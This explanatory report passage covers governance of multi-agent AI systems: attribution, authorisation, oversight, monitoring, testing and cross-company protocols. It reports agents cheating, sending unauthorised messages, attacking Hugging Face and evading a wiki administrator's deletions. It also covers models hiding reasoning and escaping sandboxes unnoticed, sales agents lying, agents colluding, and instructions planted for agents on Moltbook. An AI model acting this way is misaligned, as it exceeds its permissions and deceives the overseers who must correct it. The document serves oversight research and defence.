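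OpenAI's own findings largely support him. The company set the impossible tasks, left its monitors off and let the run of 27 June continue. Its training had also rewarded agents for cheating and sending unauthorised messages. In a test it built later, adding the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. Conditions that OpenAI controlled therefore made a large difference, even if it had reasons to remove some safeguards from a test of hacking ability.

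The agents' conduct still matters for deciding what to guard against. The group did things that Wijk and colleagues doubt a single agent could have done, and agents under similar conditions made different choices. But OpenAI, rather than the agents it ran, can answer to Hugging Face for the damage. It remains unclear whether OpenAI's staff made reasonable decisions with what they knew in June, because the outside investigators could not examine that question.

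### Another group on a German wiki

Nine days after the two reports, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd et al., 2026) described a second case. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had left about 18,000 posts on public websites, most of them on DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers. The agents were answering timed questions that required looking things up online, and they were supposed to be able to read websites but not write to them. They used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. When one agent noticed that the wiki's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it made a backup whose name began with ZZZ.

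The agents first managed to post on 24 May, and activity jumped on 16 June. The first visits to the wiki from internet addresses linked to OpenAI came on 21 June, and the posts almost stopped the next day. Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI had discovered the group and stepped in. If so, someone at the company knew about this unauthorised message board several days before on-call staff decided not to stop a test over another such board. The researchers could see only the posts, not the agents' reasoning or OpenAI's internal records.

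They think this group was probably separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the two were unrelated and that the wiki would not have belonged in a report on the Hugging Face incident. Fortune (2026) reports that the New York politician Alex Bores asked whether OpenAI had deliberately withheld information from Congress. Volunteers soon found more sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

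### What OpenAI says it has changed

OpenAI stopped all work with the main model and locked its files away. It also paused part of the training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

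Other changes address the group behaviour more directly. OpenAI is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. It is also writing rules on which events staff must escalate, who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. These events include unauthorised coordination between agents, so the decision to escalate a discovery like the one on 27 June should no longer depend on the judgement of whoever is on call. OpenAI has not said whether its safety staff will be able to block a restart on their own, as Singh proposes.

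## Why can no single overseer follow the whole system?

OpenAI owned every agent in the July 2026 incident, yet it learned of their attack on Hugging Face only after the attack ended. An owner can set rules for its agents, read their records and switch them off, but someone still has to know which agent to correct, which request to refuse and when to step in. Adding agents makes each of the four governance practices (attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation) harder, even when one organisation controls them all.

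### Finding the step that caused a failure

Suppose the office firm now runs ten agents, and the planning agent schedules the call to the landlord for May, after the notice deadline. The manager wants to know which agent to fix. If the system saved only what each agent wrote, she can't tell whether the planning agent never received the deadline or received it and ignored it.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) tests how much such gaps matter, using records that also include what each agent read. According to the summary in *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), these full records improved attribution by up to 76.5% over records of the agents' outputs alone. But full records don't settle every case. Before the three annotators in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* discussed their answers, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step.

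A record also has to distinguish the agents and lead back to a person. If ten agents log in through one shared account, all their actions appear under the same name. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy its own lasting identity, tied to a named owner, and they point out that mature identity standards already make this possible. An agent that serves several people has to record whom it was working for on each task.

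Even with a complete record, the important step can be hard to find. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define what to look for. Let τ be the whole run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now correct the action that agent i took at step t, let the later steps change accordingly, and call the new run τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾. The original action was a decisive error if

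Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

In other words, correcting that one step would have turned failure into success. If several steps qualify, the definition selects the earliest.

For example, the commute agent assumes 60 desks at step 3, the rent agent searches for offices of that size at step 8, and a reviewing agent approves the report at step 15. Either a correct number at step 3 or a proper review at step 15 would have saved the report. Under the definition, the commute agent is at fault, but the firm might gain more by fixing the reviewer, which could then catch other mistakes too. For this reason, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure can have several valid explanations, which point to different steps and agents.

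### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. Labelling took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

The researchers then had language models do the same job. A model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. On the logs from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, no method found the step more than 8.8% of the time.

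Methods from 2026 do much better. The best results on identifying the faulty step come from EMFA, which Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. EMFA starts from the wrong final answer and works backwards through the steps that supplied its information. It then works forwards, marking where an error entered, spread or disappeared, and separately looks for agents stuck in a loop. This leaves at most four candidates. For each one, a model judges whether a correction would have made the run succeed.

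| Method | Agent, hand-designed system | Step, hand-designed system | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Model reads the whole log | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| CHIEF, the best earlier method for steps | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

EMFA beat CHIEF by only 3.4 points on the hand-designed system's 58 logs, a difference of two logs. It clearly improved on the 2025 methods, but most of that improvement depends on tracing how errors spread. Without the tracing, EMFA found the step in only 1.7% of those logs.

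These results come from GPT-4o, an old model. Three newer open-weight models did worse with EMFA, finding the faulty step in 25% to 29% of the same logs. Liao and colleagues didn't test EMFA with the strongest current models. For now, a manager who relies on the best published method would choose the wrong step to correct at least half the time.

Another weakness of the benchmark, which better models can't fix, is that its labels are expert opinions about what would have happened. EMFA's verdicts are a model's estimates of the same thing. A more direct test is to correct the suspected step and run the system again. *TelemetrySuffBench* describes one method that does this. Rerunning the system takes more computing, and one successful rerun isn't proof because two runs from the same starting point can end differently.

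*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends blaming the earliest failure that the record can support. A firm with no time for reruns may be tempted to blame the agent behind the last visible error instead, but the paper warns that this "confuses detection with cause". One agent may plan badly, another may act reasonably on the bad plan, and a third may reveal the problem only because it ran a check.

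### When no single step is to blame

Some failures have no decisive step. Suppose the firm has 40 staff, and three agents handle the desk count in turn. Each adds a reasonable 10% for growth, so the count rises from 40 to 44, then 48.4, then 53.2. The firm can afford at most 45 desks, so the search fails.

If any one agent drops its margin, the total is still 48.4 desks, which is too many. So none of the three steps meets the definition of a decisive error, and a method that must pick one will pick wrongly. The search succeeds only if two of the agents drop their margins.

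Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and conclude that such an outcome can be attributed only to the participating agents together. Better logs would show the three margins, but no single margin caused the outcome. The firm can still decide in advance who is accountable for the result. If a named manager is accountable for the desk count, she has to explain why nobody set a rule on growth margins, whichever agent added the last one.

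### Borrowed permissions

Authorisation can fail even when every agent stays within its own permissions. The rent agent is allowed to arrange viewings but not to spend money, and the firm's payments agent is allowed to pay bills of up to $5,000. The rent agent finds a good office and writes to the payments agent, "Please send the $2,000 holding deposit today so that we don't lose it." If the payments agent sends the deposit, it stays within its limit, but the rent agent has in effect spent money it had no permission to spend.

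The payments agent confirms that the amount is below the limit and pays. It has permission to make payments, but nobody with the authority to commit the firm has approved this one. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority to carry out a request that the sender had no right to make.

The problem is older than language models, but Reid and colleagues think these models are particularly prone to it. Models generally don't learn to question the authority of whoever writes the prompt, and the payments agent receives the rent agent's message as part of its prompt. In the July incident, one agent similarly accepted another's GO as authorisation. In some systems, an agent can also get around a restriction by starting a new agent with the permission it lacks.

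The main remedy is to narrow authority at every delegation. An agent can pass on only permissions that it holds itself, and only those that the task requires:

recipient's permissions for the task ⊆ sender's permissions ∩ permissions the task needs

Suppose the manager lets an orchestrator arrange viewings and spend up to $500 on the search. The orchestrator gives the rent agent permission only to arrange viewings. When the rent agent asks the payments agent to pay a deposit, the software that controls payments checks both the payments agent's limit and the authority behind the request. The rent agent has no spending permission to pass on, so the software refuses, however urgent the message sounds.

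The firm also needs to recheck approval at each sensitive action. If the manager approves a deposit on Monday and withdraws her approval on Tuesday, a chain of agents that checked only at the start could still pay on Wednesday. Reid and colleagues recommend that withdrawing permission interrupt work already under way.

These checks work best when an ordinary program runs them, because persuasive messages can't get it to make an exception. However, the checks don't assess whether a permitted action is wise. Narrow permissions also require agents to ask people for approval more often, which adds to the reviewers' workload.

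### Sub-agents that keep running

Stopping a system can be as difficult as limiting it. An orchestrator might start three agents to contact landlords, each of which starts three more to follow up on the replies. If the manager then decides to renew the lease and stops the orchestrator, the other twelve agents are still running and may go on arranging viewings that are no longer needed.

Recursive shutdown sends a stop signal from the orchestrator to its three agents, and from each of those to its own three. This requires the system to record which agent started which. If each agent has to pass the signal on, a crashed agent could leave the three below it running, so it is safer for the hosting platform to stop all the recorded agents directly.

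Reid and colleagues add two limits for when the signal fails. Each agent can have a fixed lifespan, so an orphan with a one-hour limit stops within the hour. The platform can also cap how many sub-agents run at once and how much computing power they use. The manager may still have to apologise to some landlords, because neither limit undoes what the agents have already done.

### What one reviewer can see

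Now suppose the firm has 50 agents, and each takes four consequential actions a minute, such as sending an email or changing a shared file. That makes 50 × 4 × 60 = 12,000 actions an hour. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each can check 120 an hour, or 1% of them. Checking everything would take 100 reviewers working without a break.

More reviewers could handle the volume of actions, but that wouldn't help them see how the actions fit together. Fifty agents form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and a decision may depend on messages between several agents. With 100 reviewers, the person who sees the lease agent's note might never see the planning agent's response. Each action could look sensible on its own, as each of the three growth margins did.

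Software can make the record easier to follow. Reid and colleagues suggest a diagram of how information moves between agents, a short readable header on each handoff, and tools that search, group and summarise the logs. They suggest testing these tools by asking reviewers to reconstruct a finished job, then measuring how long the reviewers take and which handoffs they miss.

People also become worse at reviewing under this kind of load. They begin to trust the system's output and stop forming their own view, which psychologists call automation bias. After many approval requests, they pay less attention and start approving by reflex, and over the years they may lose the skill to do the work themselves. The approval records don't show any of this, because a careless approval looks the same as a careful one.

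### Risk levels, sampling and planted errors

The firm can save its reviewer for the actions that matter most. An automatic rule could allow low-risk, reversible actions and send her anything irreversible, unusual or expensive. If it sends her one action in 200, she receives 60 an hour, and reviewing them takes half her time.

The other 11,940 actions now pass without review, and some of them may be in the wrong category. To find out, the reviewer can spend her remaining half hour on 60 of them chosen at random. If 1% of the unreviewed actions are faulty, the chance of finding at least one is

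1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

Over an eight-hour day, with 480 checks, the chance rises to about 99%. Sampling therefore works well against frequent mistakes, but it gives almost no protection against a single disastrous action, which has a 0.5% chance of being in the hour's sample.

The firm can test the reviewer herself by planting known mistakes in the queue and counting how many she catches. Suppose she catches 28 out of 40, but catches 38 out of 40 similar mistakes when she has plenty of time. The difference of ten is a rough measure of how many more mistakes she misses because of the workload. With only 40 cases, her true catch rate could easily be ten points above or below the measured 70%, and the test covers only the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought to plant.

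Reid and colleagues would use such measurements to set a limit on each reviewer's load. The firm would track the catch rate, the time spent on each approval and the length of the queue. If these measures get worse, it would slow the agents down, pause less important ones or add reviewers. Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent and reverse its work, and they should make some of the decisions themselves to keep in practice.

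The evidence for these measures is mostly indirect. Research on people supports the diagnosis of fatigue and automation bias, and basic statistics shows what sampling can and can't find. Reid and colleagues recommend the measures as controls, but their recommendations are not based on trials with large teams of agents. Planted errors perhaps have the strongest support, because a firm that uses them collects its own evidence.

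### AI monitors and their blind spots

Only another machine can read 12,000 actions an hour, so developers often have one AI model watch another. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring. Probes examine the model's internal activity, and then a model reviews what the agent did. An investigative agent and a further automated investigation follow before people respond. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

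One layer of monitoring isn't enough. Suppose 12 of the 12,000 actions are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 11 correct alerts and 120 false ones. These are more than one reviewer can handle, and checking over 90% of them is wasted effort. A second layer can remove many of the false alerts, but it can't catch harmful actions that the first layer missed.

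Correlated errors weaken monitoring just as they weaken voting. A second monitor adds little if it runs on the same model as the first, and a monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may accept mistakes it would have made itself. Reid and colleagues add that an AI judge may be too agreeable towards the work it is judging.

Monitors can also lose their value if developers use them in training. An agent that gets a lower reward whenever a monitor flags its behaviour may learn to avoid being flagged without changing the behaviour. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the monitors' scores, and the content of messages between agents, out of the training signal. They also suggest rewording messages before delivery, which would block many, but not all, hidden codes between agents.

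### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Many monitors depend on an agent's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before it acts. This reasoning doesn't always match what the agent then does, but it is still one of the best available clues to the agent's plans. Reid and colleagues call it fortunate that current agents reason in ordinary language, and warn that training for performance could make their reasoning less readable.

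*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might weaken. By December, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had evidence that oversight was weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can use a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

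One of the tests measured how hard a problem a model can solve without writing anything down. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for the models tested before it. If a model can work out a plan of that difficulty silently, a monitor that reads reasoning has no written record of the plan to check.

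In another test, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them overall. The researchers had also switched off its safeguards, so the test measures what the model can do, not how often it would do this in ordinary use.

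In UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, but they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The paper still treats monitors as a core way to stop an agent before it causes harm, but the institute sees no sign that the trend toward harder monitoring will reverse by itself.

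In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models with better basic training can do more without written reasoning. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give models more control over what they write. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

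This makes oversight harder for a firm with 50 agents. Its monitor already has to piece together a plan from reasoning scattered across many agents, and each agent may now write down less of it. The firm can partly compensate by relying more on permissions and on checks of what agents do, neither of which depends on the agents' written reasoning.

### Why individual tests do not add up

Agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together, so testing each one before use may not reduce the need to watch it afterwards. Suppose the firm adds a booking agent, which always reserves a second viewing in case the first falls through, and a calendar agent, which cancels any viewing that clashes with another. The booking agent passes its test on a calendar that nobody else edits, and the calendar agent passes on a fixed list of clashes. Neither test covers both agents changing the same calendar.

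When the booking agent and the calendar agent run together, the booking agent reserves a backup for the same hour, the calendar agent cancels it, and the booking agent reserves it again. By morning, a landlord has received forty confirmations and forty cancellations. Both agents did what their tests required, but the tests could not have revealed the loop because each included only one agent.

Ordinary mistakes also accumulate. *Maat* gives a simple approximation for a chain in which each of n stages succeeds with probability p. If the stages fail independently, the whole chain succeeds with probability

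R ≈ pⁿ

If ten agents each pass 95% of their tests and fail independently, they would complete a ten-stage job correctly only about 60% of the time. Real agents aren't independent, since a later one may catch an earlier mistake or make it worse, so *Maat* uses this calculation to build intuition, not as a forecast.

Testing the whole system takes a large number of runs. If each agent could be in only ten states, three agents would have 1,000 combinations and ten agents would have 10 billion. Outcomes also vary from run to run, so one success is weak evidence that the system is reliable. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than 1% of the time, a firm needs 299 runs in a row without a failure. Lowering the limit to 0.1% raises that number to about 3,000.

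Those runs cover one version of the system in one set of conditions. The agents and the links between them may change while the system is in use, and the agents adapt to each other and to their surroundings. Reid and colleagues describe a wide gap between the simplified simulations that researchers can feasibly run and what happens in practice. They suggest starting with a few agents and a short list of permitted actions, then expanding as the results justify it.

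They also raise two alternatives to approving a system once, in advance. Agents could submit each plan for approval, or a firm could treat a new system like an apprentice and give it more freedom as it builds a record. Reviewing every plan would overload the reviewer again. The comparison with an apprentice is limited because a firm can't hold an agent answerable for what it does.

### Breaking the system on purpose

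Fault injection makes system tests more informative by causing rare events that a normal run might never include. Engineers disconnect an agent, delay a reply, corrupt a message or return two contradictory search results, then see whether the rest of the system contains the fault, recovers from it or makes it worse. The office firm could change the notice deadline from March to May in one handoff and see whether any other agent flags the discrepancy.

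*Maat* used this method in 522 trials of six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents each, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The faults were errors in data the agents treated as reliable, such as a false discount or a wrong patient identity. In some trials, a program checked each handoff against written rules and could stop the work.

Some workflows did better than others without outside help. In software development, the rule checks barely changed the score in the trials that allowed a fair comparison. *Maat* points out that agents in this workflow worked in parallel and could go back to the original specification, which gave them other chances to notice a mistake.

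The trials also revealed problems with the checks. The program stopped the work 94 times, and a manual review found that 35 of these stops were false alarms. The hospital workflow was the worst, with no verified link to a planted fault in 16 of its 22 stops. If every stop without such a link counts as failed work, the checks lowered the score in four of the six workflows.

The first version of the study did not show this because its scoring gave full marks for almost any early stop in several workflows. False alarms therefore counted as successes, and the study reported an improvement in all six workflows. A firm that plants faults in its own system should record why each check stopped the work, and include some runs without faults to see how often the checks stop those too.

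## Who governs when the agents belong to different owners?

A company can read its own agents' records, change their permissions and switch them off, but it can't do any of this to another company's agents. Suppose the office firm has chosen its new building and needs 45 desks there before its lease ends on 30 June. Its purchasing agent finds a furniture supplier on an online marketplace, and the supplier's sales agent replies. Both companies have accepted the marketplace's terms, so the purchase falls under federated governance.

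### One purchase between two companies

The purchasing agent sends an order with the entry "deadline: 30 June". The firm means the desks must be assembled in the new office by that date. The supplier's systems use the same field for the last day an order can leave the warehouse. The sales agent accepts, the desks leave on 30 June, and they arrive four days later.

Both agents used the word correctly by their own company's definition, and a program checking the form would find a valid date. Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence and warn that a field such as "authorised" can cause the same problem. A dishonest supplier could also choose whichever reading suits it.

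The marketplace can reduce the risk by defining its terms for everyone. It can also require both agents to acknowledge the terms before either commits. The acknowledgement has to spell out what will happen, for example "45 desks, assembled on the second floor by 5 p.m. on 30 June", because two agents that both repeat "deadline: 30 June" will appear to agree even if they interpret it differently.

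When the desks arrive late, the office manager wants to know why. Her records end with the supplier's acceptance of the order, and she can't see the supplier's records, which show how its sales agent passed the date to the warehouse. To combine these records, the companies need a shared way to identify agents and a log that neither can alter unnoticed. Each company can also sign its part with a cryptographic key. As Reid and colleagues point out, a signature shows that the company vouches for its record but doesn't prove that the record is true.

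An agent could also agree to too high a price. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer lowers its agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during the negotiation, but the agent doesn't recheck the limit and closes the deal above it. If the desks were bought this way for $18,000, the supplier might already have bought timber and booked a carrier by the time the manager noticed. Neither of them could settle the cancellation and the supplier's costs alone.

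The firm also cannot assume that the order is void just because no person approved it. Nearly all US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody reviewed the terms.

If the marketplace held each large order for a 24-hour cooling-off period, the manager could withdraw before the supplier spent anything. The marketplace's terms should also specify who decides disputes and what evidence counts, since each company can honestly claim that its agent acted correctly.

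Data is even harder to take back than an order. If the purchasing agent sends the supplier a floor plan with staff names, the firm can delete its own copy but not the supplier's. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents work with placeholders instead of names, while a separate program fills in only the details the recipient is allowed to see.

The firm can't easily test the purchase in advance because it can't put the supplier's agent in its own test environment. It could have a copy of its purchasing agent play the supplier, but the copy would probably understand "deadline" the same way, so the test would pass. A joint test with the supplier's real agent would be more likely to expose the difference, so Reid and colleagues recommend that shared agreements require such tests.

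### When the companies' interests conflict

The firm and the supplier both want the sale to go through, but they disagree about the price. A sales agent instructed to maximise revenue might falsely claim that another customer is about to take the last desks, even if nobody at the supplier told it to lie. Reid and colleagues cite trading simulations in which agents bargained in bad faith. An agent could also deliver several small orders honestly and then cheat on a large one.

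A marketplace can publish each agent's past conduct, which gives agents a reason to behave well if they plan to return and can't change their names.

Some failures benefit the companies whose agents cause them. Suppliers' agents may keep prices high without exchanging a message, as the two firms in the market experiment did. Reid and colleagues cite evidence from German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three stations after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. This evidence shows that software can have this effect in a real market, although those algorithms were not language models. The suppliers lose nothing from such an arrangement, so they have little reason to look for it. The marketplace therefore has to require monitoring and compare prices across all suppliers.

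Buyers' agents can also disrupt a market by reacting the same way. If thousands of them switch to the cheapest supplier at once, that supplier may run short and raise its price, which sends them all to the next cheapest. Requiring a delay between an agent's decision and the transaction would slow this cycle, but it would also slow ordinary purchases.

### What remains without a shared contract

Without the marketplace, the purchasing agent finds the supplier in a public directory, and the two companies have agreed on nothing in advance. They have no shared definition of "deadline" and no cooling-off period, and the firm may not know which company it is dealing with. The firm still has its own controls and can still go to court, but a lawsuit requires a defendant that somebody can find, and courts work far more slowly than the agents do.

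The firm's safest option is to limit what the agent can do. It could let the agent collect quotes, treat everything the agent reads as information and never as instructions, and have a person place the order. The firm would then lose most of the time savings from automation.

Otherwise, the firm needs some reason to trust the supplier's agent. Ratings from other agents could provide one, but a single party can inflate them by creating many agents that praise each other, which is called a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could establish only about 17,000 human owners for more than 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88, according to Reid and colleagues. Owning 88 agents isn't fraud, but a rating system that counts each agent separately would give their owner 88 votes.

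Anything the agent reads on the way may also contain hostile instructions. Another assessment of Moltbook found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents. An agent that obeys such a post can pass the instructions on to agents at companies that have never visited the site. Tools can also carry hostile instructions, and a public tool directory may have no one to remove malicious tools.

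Payment companies have started to restore part of the missing framework. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets a cardholder authorise an agent to buy things. The merchant and the banks on both sides can see that an agent made the purchase. This gives the two companies some common rules for the payment, although they can still disagree about what the agent ordered and when it should arrive.

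### What the communication protocols leave out

Two protocols have become common ways to connect agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets out how an agent reaches tools and data, such as the supplier's stock list. Agent2Agent (A2A) sets out how one agent finds another, gives it a task and receives the result. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Downloads do not measure how many agents use the protocol.

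The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes a protocol meant to let independent agents work together without access to each other's internals. This suits companies that want to keep their systems private, but the protocol leaves much of the desk purchase uncovered.

| What the purchase needs | What MCP and A2A supply | What somebody else must supply |
|---|---|---|
| An identified owner | A signed description that ties an A2A agent to a web domain | Proof of which company or person answers for the agent |
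| Authority | Access checks, and in A2A a way to pause a task for approval | What the approval covers, how long it lasts and how to withdraw it |
| Shared records | Identifiers that both companies can put in their logs | A common log, and a rule for when the logs disagree |
| Agreed terms | A common message format | The meaning of "deadline" |
| Dispute settlement | Nothing | A contract, a marketplace or a court |

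AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains the gap in authority in detail. The AGNTCY project offers its own identity service for agents, so it has an interest in showing that the gap matters, but the paper quotes the A2A specification directly.

Suppose the supplier's agent won't reserve the desks until somebody authorises the $18,000. Since version 1.0, released in March 2026, A2A has let the agent pause the task and ask for authorisation. The purchasing agent can pause its own task too, and the request passes up the chain to the manager, who approves it. The specification doesn't define what her approval permits, when it expires or how she can revoke it, but it does forbid agents from assuming that it covers later messages in the same task. If the supplier then adds $900 for assembly, her approval doesn't automatically cover the extra charge, but the two companies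 have to build the check that enforces this.

An A2A message also has no field that names the requested action. The purchasing agent might write "Please go ahead with the desks", and the supplier's agent has to infer whether that means reserve or buy. A program can easily block an action called "buy", but it can't reliably detect a request to buy in free text. It can check MCP requests because they name the tool. AGNTCY suggests that A2A senders declare the action in an optional extension. The declaration must only narrow what the sender may do, or an agent could gain permissions by claiming them.

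From early on, A2A has not covered how agents get their credentials. The version Google published in May 2025 required an agent to authenticate every request but left companies to arrange the keys or tokens. A firm may therefore have to register each of its agents with each partner. With ten agents and 30 suppliers, it would have 300 registrations to keep up to date. A draft internet standard would let each agent identify itself with a web address that lists its public keys, so the firm would maintain ten pages instead. The July 2026 version of MCP already recommends this method where no earlier registration exists.

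Record-keeping has improved less. MCP Directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* describes standard trace identifiers that can be sent with each request, which would help two companies match their logs if they agreed to share them. In a preview of the release, the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, listed MCP's built-in logging among the deprecated features, so companies need to keep records by other means.

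Two companies that use the same protocol may use different versions of it. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that an A2A request without a version number counts as version 0.3, not the latest one.

### Identifiers and shared infrastructure

Several proposals would supply the missing parts. AGNTCY's service gives each agent an identifier and a signed badge that describes it and names its publisher. Another company can check the badge even if it has never dealt with the publisher, but it still has to decide whether to trust the badge's issuer.

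A badge shows whose agent it is but not what the agent is currently allowed to do. AGNTCY therefore proposes a separate permission for each task, though its service doesn't issue these yet. For the desks, the permission would name the manager who approved the purchase, the agents she delegated it to, the permitted action and an expiry time. It would also be tied to a secret key, so a thief couldn't use a copy without the key.

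OpenAI's July incident supports assigning permissions to tasks instead of agents less clearly than AGNTCY suggests. The agents got into Hugging Face partly with credentials they had found online, and tighter permissions on OpenAI's side would not have stopped those credentials from working. To make them useless, Hugging Face would have needed to tie its credentials to a key.

*AAP* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body in July 2026, combines agent identity with short-lived permissions, delegation between agents and mutual trust between the organisations that issue credentials. It would also notify every participating organisation within a set time when a permission is revoked. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it has no official standing.

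In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call for infrastructure outside the agents to attribute actions to agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and undo harmful actions. They compare it to the systems that made the internet usable for commerce, such as HTTPS, the protocol behind secure websites.

In the desk purchase, an identity system would tie the purchasing agent to the firm, and a certificate could confirm its spending limit. A commitment device, such as a deposit held by a third party, would give the supplier confidence that the firm will pay. If the order turned out to be a mistake, a rollback system could cancel it and return the deposit, but it could not restore timber that the supplier had already cut.

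Tying every agent to a person or company reduces privacy. A buyer may not want each shop to know who is asking about a product. Reid and colleagues point to cryptographic methods that let an agent prove one fact, such as that it has enough money, without revealing the account balance. The same approach could let an agent prove that a person or company is responsible for it and reveal the name only in a dispute, though a trusted party would have to hold the name.

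The larger obstacle is that nobody issues agent identities that everyone accepts. Reid and colleagues describe the technical standards as mature. They compare the missing issuer to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates and helped make encrypted connections almost universal. A company that sells agents can identify its own, but it has no reason to identify agents that people run on their own computers.

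Revoking credentials is also an unsolved problem. Unless someone stays in contact with everyone who might check a credential, the people checking it may not learn that it has been revoked. Current systems instead issue credentials that expire quickly. That works for an agent that buys desks in an afternoon but is awkward for one that runs for months.

### Markets with built-in rules

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Virtual Agent Economies* that people design the markets in which agents trade before they emerge by accident. They classify these markets by origin and by how easily problems can spread from them to the human economy. A market for computing time that uses its own currency is fairly well isolated from the human economy, unlike one in which agents spend their owners' dollars.

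Tomašev and colleagues suggest allocating scarce resources by auction and giving the agents of different users equal starting budgets. If 100 employees' agents all request the same meeting room, each would bid according to how much its user needs it. Setting equal budgets per person, not per agent, would stop a senior employee from always winning. The researchers also describe "mission economies", markets that reward agents for contributing to a shared goal.

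Markets can make inequality worse, as the same group warns. Reid and colleagues summarise the argument: a more capable agent makes better deals, earns more, and can then buy the computing power to become more capable still. They cite an experiment in which stronger agents did get better results in negotiations, but the rest of the cycle remains a prediction. Taxes, spending ceilings or regular resets could interrupt the cycle if somebody has the authority to impose them, but nobody has yet run a mission economy at scale.

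### What official texts require

Among the main official texts relevant to interacting agents, the EU AI Act is binding law, while Singapore's framework, the joint security guidance and the US standards work are voluntary.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It applies to any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including agents bought from somebody else. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* stresses that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, even though the framework is voluntary. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update on 20 May added case studies of multi-agent systems and third-party agents.

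Reid and colleagues cite the January version for two measures that would help across company boundaries. Companies can map in advance which data will pass between them. They can also tag each piece of data with its origin and keep the tag through every handoff, so they can trace a harmful instruction back to its source.

The joint guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) comes from security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies involved, announced it on 1 May. It is the most detailed of these texts on how agents should deal with each other. The agencies recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic identity and that systems refuse any agent missing from a trusted registry. They also recommend one audit log for all exchanges between agents, and an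 expiry time and written record for every delegation.

These measures are easiest to apply inside one organisation. The office firm can register its own agents, but it needs a way to check the supplier's agents before adding them, and the two companies must agree before they can keep a single log. The agencies also suggest having several agents approve actions of moderate risk, and adding a person when the stakes are high. Extra approvals may add little if the agents share a model.

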